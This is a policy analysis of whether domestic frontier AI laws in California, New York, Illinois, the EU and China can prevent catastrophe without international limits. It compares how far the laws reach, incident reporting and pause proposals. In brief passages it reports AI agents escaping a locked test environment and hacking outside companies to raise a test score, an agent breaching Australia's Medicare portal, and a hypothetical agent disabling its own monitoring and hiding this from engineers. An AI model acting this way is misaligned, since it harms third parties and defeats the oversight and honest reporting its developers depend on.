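# Can National AI Rules Prevent Catastrophe Without International Limits if Advanced AI Arrives Soon?

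## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Frontier AI regulation is the law that applies to companies training the most capable AI models. As of December 2026, it consists of domestic rules, which a country, a US state or the European Union adopts on its own authority, without a matching commitment from anyone else. International limits would be restrictions on AI development that two or more states accept together, with some way to check that each complies. No such limits exist yet. People disagree about whether domestic rules alone can prevent a catastrophe if very powerful AI arrives within a few years, partly because they dispute the facts and partly because they mean different things by the terms.

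### A law in California and a model in Beijing

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, is subject to a California law, SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to a state office, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Moonshot AI is a start-up in Beijing, where California has no inspectors and little prospect of collecting a fine. In July 2026, Moonshot unveiled a model called Kimi K3 and said it performed nearly as well as Fable, Anthropic's frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026).

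How K3 compared with the best US models depends on the task. Two government testing bodies, one British and one American, had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 on average and the best US models reached 28.5. Yet K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged K3 to be at least four months behind the American frontier and probably six.

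By October the gap looked smaller. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the upgraded Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 1,846 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, against 1,866 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, though Opus kept a clear lead on the exam-style benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. No Californian official had asked Moonshot to limit the new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, but it deliberately did so, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). The model's score on an independent index of cyber skills nevertheless rose from 41 to 64. Both reports can be true if Moonshot taught the model to refuse certain requests but left the underlying skill in place.

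That possibility matters because Moonshot's flagship models are open-weight. Weights are the numerical parameters a model learns in training, and a developer that publishes them lets anyone download, run and alter the model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that users can remove safeguards more easily from an open-weight model than from a closed one, and that the developer can never recall the copies.

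Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which lets a follower gain some of a leader's progress cheaply. Mowshowitz calls K3 "somewhat distilled". The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's weak results on cyber exploits, but neither source settles whether K3 was distilled.

Lawmakers often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models a law covers. It is usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need more than three thousand years to reach that total, and ten thousand such chips running continuously would need about 116 days. Training compute is useful because a company can calculate it before training starts. But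 it is becoming less reliable because developers now improve results by spending more compute when a model answers a question, which a training threshold does not capture.

### From disclosure to a ban

A rule can fall short because it requires too little, as well as because it applies in too few places. Even within California, SB 53 would not have let the state hold back a model with safeguards as weak as K3's. The law requires a developer to write a plan and follow it, but the developer decides most of what the plan contains.

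The measures available to a government can be ranked roughly by strength. The weakest is disclosure, in which a company publishes its safety plan and a summary of its test results. Incident reporting comes next. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Both measures depend on what the company notices and how honestly it reports it. A mandatory audit is stronger because it adds an independent reviewer. SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, included annual third-party audits and a duty to be able to shut a model down completely, and SB 53 left out both, as the law firm ZwillGen notes.

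A stronger power is the power to block a release. The US government used something close to it on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. It objected that the order rested on one narrow method of getting around its safeguards, but wrote that government should be able to block unsafe deployments if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. Fortune (2026) reported that the government relaxed the controls about two weeks later and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5. Moonshot unveiled K3 later in July.

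The strictest measure is a cap or ban on training itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes an international version called a "Halt", a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until researchers have good grounds for thinking they can resume safely. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards extinction as a likely result of the present course.

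Domestic rules and international limits can each be weak or strict. For example, a treaty could require its members only to make their companies publish safety plans, while a single country could ban large training runs. California's disclosure requirements and a global moratorium differ in both strictness and geographic reach, so any advantage of the moratorium may come from either or both.

### Three meanings of "adequate"

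People who call domestic rules inadequate may be making quite different claims. They may mean that a rule fails the most demanding standard, which is to prevent the catastrophe on its own. They may mean that it fails a more modest one, which is to improve on having no rule by lowering the danger from the developers it reaches. Or they may mean that it does more harm than good once its side effects are counted, including those in other countries.

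The duty to report incidents helps but is insufficient. If an AI agent inside a Californian company disables the software that monitors it and hides this from the engineers, SB 53 treats the deception as a critical safety incident, provided it materially raises catastrophic risk. The company must then tell the state within 15 days of discovering it. The state may pass the report to the federal government, which could look for the same fault elsewhere. Reporting hardly slows the company down, but it would not stop the company from continuing after it files, nor would it stop a company in Beijing with the same problem.

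With heavier measures, there is a more serious worry that they would do more harm than good. If American developers stopped training for a year, they would create less danger themselves, but a less careful rival might take the lead. Some governments conclude more broadly that regulation itself is a handicap. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the resulting cycle, in which states loosen their rules at home and engage only weakly abroad because each wants to be first. It also asks whether the sacrifice does much for national security.

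The answer also depends on the size of the catastrophe. SB 53 covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, while Barnett and Scher are concerned with human extinction. A reporting duty might help prevent the incidents SB 53 covers but fail to prevent extinction.

### Three routes to catastrophe

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A system that escaped in one country could cause damage in any other, so a state that regulated its own laboratories perfectly would remain exposed to laboratories elsewhere. But it would remove one source of the danger, perhaps the most urgent one if its companies led AI development.

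The risk of misuse by criminals or terrorists tends to depend on the least protected model that is capable enough, because an attacker needs only one. If that model's weights are open, the country it came from hardly matters. Strict safeguards on Claude achieve little if another model gives the same help. But domestic law can also protect the targets of an attack. Bengio and colleagues mention screening DNA orders as a defence against AI-assisted biological attacks, and a country can require its own suppliers to do this whichever model the attacker used.

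Whether states go to war over AI depends on what their governments believe about each other. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Two rivals could each misjudge who is stronger, or fear that the balance of power is about to shift, and go to war as a result. Some of this fear may be unwarranted. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligent AI. But unwarranted fear can also start a war, and a US company's published safety plan will not do much to reassure a rival government, which would want some way to check for itself.

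A policy can make one of these routes less likely and another more likely. Barnett and Scher rate several futures by the risk each carries. A US government project racing for global dominance gets a low rating for misuse, because it limits how far the technology spreads, but high ratings for loss of control and war. Light regulation much like today's gets high ratings for loss of control and misuse and a middling one for war. Only the international halt gets low ratings for all three. The ratings are unmeasured judgements by two people who favour a halt, but the reasoning about the government project holds up without them.

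One route can also make another more likely. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that non-great-power conflicts could raise the risk of loss of control, because the parties may deploy poorly controlled systems in settings where people struggle to notice and correct failures. The paper calls this the most speculative of its three hypotheses.

### What short timelines change

"Short timelines" is the view that AI able to cause or prevent a global catastrophe will arrive within about one to five years. Forecasters disagree about whether it is right. If it is, a law's adequacy depends partly on how quickly it can be made, because even a well-designed law cannot prevent a catastrophe that happens before it takes effect.

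California's SB 53 was introduced on 7 January 2025, according to AGORA, became law that September and took effect on 1 January 2026. That is quick, since Bengio and colleagues observe that major legislation typically takes years, while the best AI models improve noticeably from month to month. The state's first annual summary of incidents and its first review of whether the law's definitions still fit the technology are due around 1 January 2027, two years after the bill was introduced. Moonshot went from K3 to K3.1 Pro in about three months, and its models' score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 13% to 67%. If advanced AI were twenty years away, California could amend its law many times as it learned, but if it were one year away, officials might see only one summary before it arrived.

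Treaties take time as well. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that by the time governments resolve their uncertainties about AI, they may have neither the time nor the goodwill to set up international mechanisms. Governments therefore have reason both to begin talks early and not to assume that international limits would arrive in time just because domestic rules fall short.

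### Pausing alone and pausing together

Arguments about domestic rules easily turn into arguments about whether one country should stop AI development by itself. Few prominent campaigners ask for that. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter repeatedly proposes an agreement with China while the opponent keeps attacking a pause by America alone. The positions the supporter quotes are real. PauseAI, the largest activist group in the field, asks mainly for an international pause under a treaty that China also signs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate, wants major powers to declare themselves willing to stop, in large enough numbers that no country loses by joining. David Krueger, a keynote speaker at recent protests, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, followed by the United States and China and then the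 rest of the world. These are among the movement's most visible voices, though a few quotations can't establish what the whole movement wants.

Advocates of a mutual halt often acknowledge that a unilateral one would be weak. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. It says that even a pact between the two countries would probably last only a couple of years before the next closest actor caught up, unless someone enforced it worldwide.

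The six-month estimate is a good argument against a unilateral halt, but it has little bearing on a law that requires companies to report incidents while they continue training, because such a law uses up very little of the six months. "Domestic rules only" and "unilateral halt" are therefore separate positions, and someone can reject both while wanting national laws now and an international agreement later. Rendall and colleagues take nearly this position, urging the United States to pursue unilateral and cooperative safety efforts together.

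## Whom today's national and state AI laws bind

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed a law aimed at developers of the most capable AI models. The three state laws are very similar, partly because New York and Illinois borrowed from California, while the EU's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm. As of December 2026, only the Californian and European laws are in force. All four could in principle apply to foreign companies, though regulators would often struggle to make those companies comply.

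### What the four laws require

The state laws classify companies by training compute and revenue. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer", and most of the duties apply only to these large developers. Under SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, a large developer's safety plan must cover ten topics, including the capabilities it would treat as dangerous, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using its models internally. The developer may not make materially false statements about whether it follows the plan.

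Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties. They must report critical safety incidents and publish a basic notice with each new model, giving details such as its release date and intended uses. In all three states, the civil penalties for failing to do so apply only to large developers. A start-up that crossed the compute threshold and concealed an incident would therefore break the law but would not face a fine for it.

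The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and requires large developers to file a statement naming their major owners and contacts. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments let the state's Department of Financial Services write rules, so New York can add reporting duties without passing another law.

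Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models, which slightly overstates what the audits cover. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls, but doesn't have to decide whether the model is safe. A company that faithfully followed a weak plan could therefore pass.

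The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The Act has no revenue test, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with less compute. The provider must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, spells out these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, concludes that the EU regime covers more models, risks and harms than any current US state law.

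| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission |
| Revenue test for full duties | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year | None |
| Safety plan | Public; developer must follow it | Public; developer must follow it | Public; developer must follow it | Under the Code, goes to the AI Office; public summary where needed |
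| Audit | None | None | Independent, every year | None in the Act; the Code calls for outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
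| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety plan and audit from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

The laws differ more in their fines than in their duties. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, roughly the smallest that faces California's full requirements, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue. The EU could fine the same company €15 million, and its maximum fine rises with the company's size, while the American maximums are fixed.

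### What connects a foreign developer to each law

Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that SB 53 isn't expressly limited to developers based in California, and that Governor Newsom framed it as a blueprint for use beyond the state. California's authority is still limited. Its courts can hear a case only against a company with enough contact with the state, and courts generally presume that a state law does not govern conduct that takes place entirely elsewhere. An office in San Francisco would be a strong connection, and selling access to Californian customers would probably be one too. A company whose only relevant activity was training a large model in Beijing would have a good defence.

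New York's law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Deploying a model means making it available to someone else for use, modification or copying, so a foreign company that offered its model to New Yorkers would seem to be covered. Illinois uses similar words, but only for its requirement that large developers file a disclosure statement. The rest of the law has no territorial clause, so its reach is uncertain in much the same way as California's.

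Under Article 2, the EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. This includes models supplied free of charge as part of a commercial activity. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. A developer can avoid these duties by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. If another company then builds the model into a product for the EU market, that company counts as the model's provider under the Commission's 2025 guidelines.

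Publishing a model's weights can trigger all of these laws, because the states' definition of deployment includes copying and the EU treats a direct download as a way of placing a model on the market. The EU exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the European market, which would work well for a service running on the provider's servers but not for copies people had already downloaded.

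The state laws cover models that a company uses only internally more fully than EU law does. California's SB 53 applies once a developer starts a sufficiently large training run. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. New York imposes a similar duty, but the state must agree to any different schedule. The EU's duties depend mainly on a model reaching the market, so they would largely not apply to a model that an American laboratory used only for its own research. They could apply if the laboratory relied on the model to provide a product or service in Europe.

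The four laws do little to restrict a model that a state trains for its own military. In New York and Illinois, a developer must be a "person", which the laws define as an individual or a nongovernmental organisation. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the US federal government, and a foreign government could claim immunity in an American court. Under the EU's Act, public authorities can be providers, but AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are exempt.

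### Would Kimi K3 fall under SB 53 or the EU Act?

Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that Moonshot put the weights of its Kimi K3 model on the public repository Hugging Face on 27 July 2026. The company also sells access to the model. This makes K3 a useful test of how far the laws extend, although one of the numbers needed to settle whether they cover it is missing.

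A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply six by the number of parameters active at a time and by the number of tokens, or small pieces of text, in the training data. The six stands for two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how the parameters should change. Moonshot AI's technical summary, *Kimi K3*, reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token. Each training token therefore takes about 6.2 × 10^11 operations, so Moonshot would have needed about 16 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold and about 160 trillion to reach California's.

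The number of tokens Moonshot used to train K3 is unknown, but Kimi K2, an earlier model, provides a rough guide. It had 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to InfoQ's *Kimi's K2 Opensource Language Model Supports Dynamic Resource Availability and New Optimizer* (2025), which works out to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. With the same amount of data, K3 would have taken about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, and slightly more data would put it over. Reaching the Californian threshold would take about ten times as much data.

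K3 is therefore probably above the EU threshold and below California's. The estimate could be too low because it leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. SB 53 counts that compute and any later fine-tuning. Still, these additions would have to be very large to make up a tenfold difference.

Moonshot also appears to fail California's revenue test. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) cites the company's financial adviser for annual recurring revenue of more than $200 million. Recurring revenue projects current sales over a year, whereas SB 53 uses actual revenue from the previous calendar year, but Moonshot is still unlikely to have earned $500 million in 2025. Its backers include Alibaba and Tencent, which are far larger, but their revenue would count only if they controlled Moonshot or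 were under common control with it.

Even if K3 exceeded 10^26 operations, Moonshot would probably be one of the smaller frontier developers, which must report incidents but face no fine for failing to do so. California would also have to show a connection with the state. Fortune reports that the delivery company DoorDash has used an earlier Kimi model for lower-level work, and that the coding start-up Cursor used one to help build its agent. Both are based in San Francisco. But a company can run open weights on its own or rented computers without buying anything from Moonshot, so use in California doesn't necessarily mean that Moonshot has made sales there.

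The EU Act fits better because it applies regardless of revenue and Europeans can download the model. If K3 is over the threshold, Moonshot must notify the Commission within two weeks, appoint a European representative and carry out the full set of tests and safeguards. Otherwise it has lighter duties, such as having a copyright policy and summarising the training data, unless the Commission designates the model for the full duties anyway. The licence would also matter below the threshold, since the Act's open-source exemption requires one that lets people freely use, change and share the model. Moonshot's summary refers to a "Kimi K3 License", while Lv describes a modified MIT licence, which is permissive in its standard form.

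It is unknown whether Moonshot has done any of this. The Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a company with few or no assets in Europe, so its main leverage would be the threat that the company would lose European customers. That might matter to Moonshot as its sales grew, but it would matter much less to a developer that gave its models away and earned its money in China.

### Who learns of an incident

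In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia's government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

OpenAI is based in San Francisco and SB 53 was already in force, but the law may not have required the company to report the incident to anyone. The law counts only three kinds of event as critical safety incidents: a catastrophe that has happened, death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or tampering with its weights, and a model's deception of its developer. A breach with minor effects would probably count only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring.

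If the breach had counted, OpenAI would have reported it to California's Office of Emergency Services. The state may share such reports with its legislature, governor and agencies and with the federal government, but the law doesn't mention foreign governments. Illinois has almost the same list. New York's regulator may share reports with "other governmental entities", which might include Australia's, but it has no duty to. Only the 24-hour rule for imminent danger might lead a company to contact a foreign authority directly, since it requires a warning to whichever agency is appropriate.

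The EU arrangement has the same limitation. The Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, a shorter deadline than California's. But the report goes to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to authorities in EU member states. An Australian official would still depend on the company or another government choosing to share the information.

### China's own rules

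Moonshot does face binding regulation in China. The country's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A service that can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. In practice, a company needs official clearance before launching a major chatbot, so the government has more control over releases than California has under SB 53.

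The assessment concentrates on a model's output. A technical standard issued in 2024 listed 31 risks, including discrimination, infringements of privacy and content that violates "core socialist values". Developers had to prepare a bank of questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of those tested. Separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. Since November 2025, China has also required ordinary network operators to report more serious cyber incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one.

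These rules leave gaps similar to those in EU law. The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they don't cover a model used only inside a laboratory or released only abroad. They also don't require developers to publish a plan for preventing mass casualties or loss of control. China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses loss of control, particularly in its second version, published in September 2025, but it is voluntary. A Chinese regulator could therefore examine Kimi's answers about politics in detail without checking whether the model might evade its developer's control.

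### The federal government and Congress

The Trump administration has tried to restrain the states while relying mostly on voluntary arrangements with companies. According to CSIS, a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply when federal law pre-empts it or when it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

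The administration grew more concerned about safety in April 2026, after Anthropic gave limited access to Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, raised the possibility of an order requiring companies to prove that such models were safe before release. The order that followed in June was much weaker, setting up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, also made testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. The government did restrict Fable and Mythos in June, but it used export controls, which were not designed as a general safety regime.

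Two days after the voluntary order, a House group led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would override state laws on AI development for three years. It would replace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois with similar federal duties, using the same $500 million revenue test. State attorneys general would keep the power to enforce them, and fines could reach $1 million a day, far above the current state limits. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would make today's minimum protections the maximum states could require.

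Senate negotiators have discussed a stronger measure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that their draft would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. This bill, too, would override state laws. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks. As of 14 September, they had published no text and were still arguing over who should run the safety tests. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies with models advanced enough for the bill to cover, which leaves open how it would treat comparable foreign models.

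The most restrictive proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill has not become law, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. In November Casar described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

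## The argument that domestic rules cannot prevent catastrophe while others race

Even if Congress banned superintelligence in the United States, a laboratory in Beijing could go on trying to build it. Many people conclude that no domestic rule, however strict, can prevent a global catastrophe while developers elsewhere keep racing. Their argument has four premises:

1. A single AI project, anywhere in the world, can cause a global catastrophe.
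2. Projects outside the regulating country can become capable enough to do so.
3. They can get there before any international agreement restrains them.
4. Domestic rules neither stop those projects nor make them safer.

Therefore, domestic rules alone are not sufficient to prevent a global catastrophe.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the word "can" limits it to the claim that some danger remains however good the domestic rules are. The remaining chance of catastrophe might be one in a hundred or one in three.

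### Who makes the argument

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the institute's draft treaty, argues that a single reckless project outside a treaty could nullify the caution of every country inside it. The team also considers a halt by the leading country alone "most likely insufficient", because the country in second place would catch up and then continue as before. That second argument, like the six-month estimate in the draft treaty, counts against a unilateral halt but has little bearing on rules that let the leading country keep developing AI.

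Some of the people who wrote today's domestic rules hold a similar view. On 3 September 2026, five lead sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws said in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) that coordinated efforts to pace AI development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework that outsiders could verify. They appealed to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they said the framework should not replace state, federal or international action.

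More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies had made a related request in July, in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to create the means to slow AI development, since every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a pause now.

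The same beliefs about foreign rivals can be used to argue for racing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Bessent mainly feared that China would pull ahead, whereas MIRI's researchers fear a superintelligence built by anyone, including an American company.

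### Whether one project is enough

The first premise is most plausible for loss of control, provided the system is capable enough. The MIRI team has in mind unaligned superintelligence, which does not reliably pursue what people intend. Nothing so far has come close to the disaster they describe. In July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. The incident shows that one developer's failure can harm organisations outside the project, but not that it can harm the whole world.

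The best objection is that other people would have capable AI too, and could use it to find and repair weaknesses before an escaped system exploited them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested pacing development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. But better defences only raise the level of capability a single project needs to become a global threat. They would have to keep improving as fast as the most dangerous system, which would be hard if that system were speeding up its own development.

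One poorly protected model may be enough for catastrophic misuse, but an attacker would still need materials, skill and some luck. It is unclear how much current models help. Anthropic (2026) said in February that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Those tests did not show that the risk was high either, and a longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that developers have more powerful models by the time they end.

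The premise applies least well to war, because a war needs at least two sides. A single project could still provoke one. The MIRI team expects that states would probably try to sabotage a country they caught rushing to build superintelligence. But that project might belong to the regulating country, and then a domestic rule could remove the provocation.

### Whether rivals depend on the leader

Judging by Moonshot's models, foreign developers can come within months of the American frontier, but it is less clear that they could pass it without American models to learn from. *America First*, an essay published on Substack soon after the employees' statement, points out a tension in what some American AI leaders claim. They warn that China will overtake the United States if American development slows, but they also attribute much of China's progress to copying American models. If the copying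 matters that much, slowing the release of new American capabilities might slow everyone, even without a treaty. American companies could even keep their lead by continuing to improve models they don't release.

This is a serious objection, but the essay calls the idea speculation and proposes that someone measure how much of each foreign release depends on public American models. It also acknowledges that Chinese laboratories have invented techniques that American ones now use. A laboratory with such skills could still advance without a model to copy, though probably more slowly. If American companies kept developing AI in private, they would still risk losing control of their unreleased systems.

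The objection is stronger for some dangers than others. A follower would have to go beyond anything it could copy to build the first superintelligence, but it would only have to reach a fixed level of capability to help a terrorist, and the leader may already have passed that level. Once the leader has passed it, slowing the leader would no longer stop the follower from reaching it.

### Whether an agreement could come first

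The third premise could be false if governments became frightened enough to act fast. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that no government would race if it understood the danger (*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). They think the winner would die along with everyone else, so even a hostile state would want a treaty and help enforce it.

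Much depends on how likely leaders think that outcome is. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a state might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of death. Some worried insiders give similar odds. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. A leader who accepted that figure might be horrified and sign a treaty, or might take the gamble.

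The appeal to self-preservation is also weaker for misuse. A country that publishes a powerful model gains customers and influence, while an attack made with the model could happen anywhere, so its leaders could fully understand the risk and still think publication worthwhile. With war, each government might want an agreement but doubt that the other would keep it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) observes that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that past arms control regimes took decades to build the necessary infrastructure and trust. The third premise is therefore probably true if advanced AI arrives soon, although a sudden change in political opinion could make it false.

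### Whether domestic rules can act abroad

The fourth premise is nearly true of transparency and reporting rules. A safety plan published in California doesn't oblige Moonshot to do anything, though Moonshot could learn from it. The premise is less convincing for domestic rules in general, because some restrict what foreign projects can obtain. A country can limit exports of advanced chips, or require its companies to guard their models against theft.

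If a foreign laboratory stole the weights of a leading American model, it would gain that model's capabilities at once, so a domestic law that prevented theft would slow that laboratory down. But protecting weights from the most capable states is extremely difficult. The research organisation RAND defines the SL5 security standard for stopping those states' top-priority operations, and Anthropic's February announcement quotes RAND's judgement that meeting the standard is "currently not possible". Companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. A domestic rule could encourage that work, but it couldn't make a foreign project safe once that project had developed an equally capable model of its own.

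Domestic rules can also protect the targets of an attack, as DNA screening does. But screening is much less useful if the attacker buys DNA in another country and the resulting disease crosses the border, and it would do little against a superintelligence that no one controlled.

### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies face the same problem as states. Anthropic's experience shows what can happen when a company promises to hold back but its competitors don't have to.

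In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. It divided safeguards into levels and required stricter ones as models became more dangerous. The company promised to pause training or delay release if the safeguards were not ready in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". The total risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME (as quoted by The Next Web) that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors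 are blazing ahead".

Anthropic gave other reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade companies and governments to act together, but the tests were too ambiguous to persuade many people. Federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. And some of the safeguards it had envisaged for later models might be impossible for any company to achieve alone.

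Version 3.0 does promise to delay under some conditions. If Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a highly capable model, it would delay its own until it could argue strongly that the risk was contained. It would also delay if all its competitors had strong safeguards and its own were worse. It no longer promises to stop when it is in a close race with careless rivals, which is the situation that the argument about domestic rules describes.

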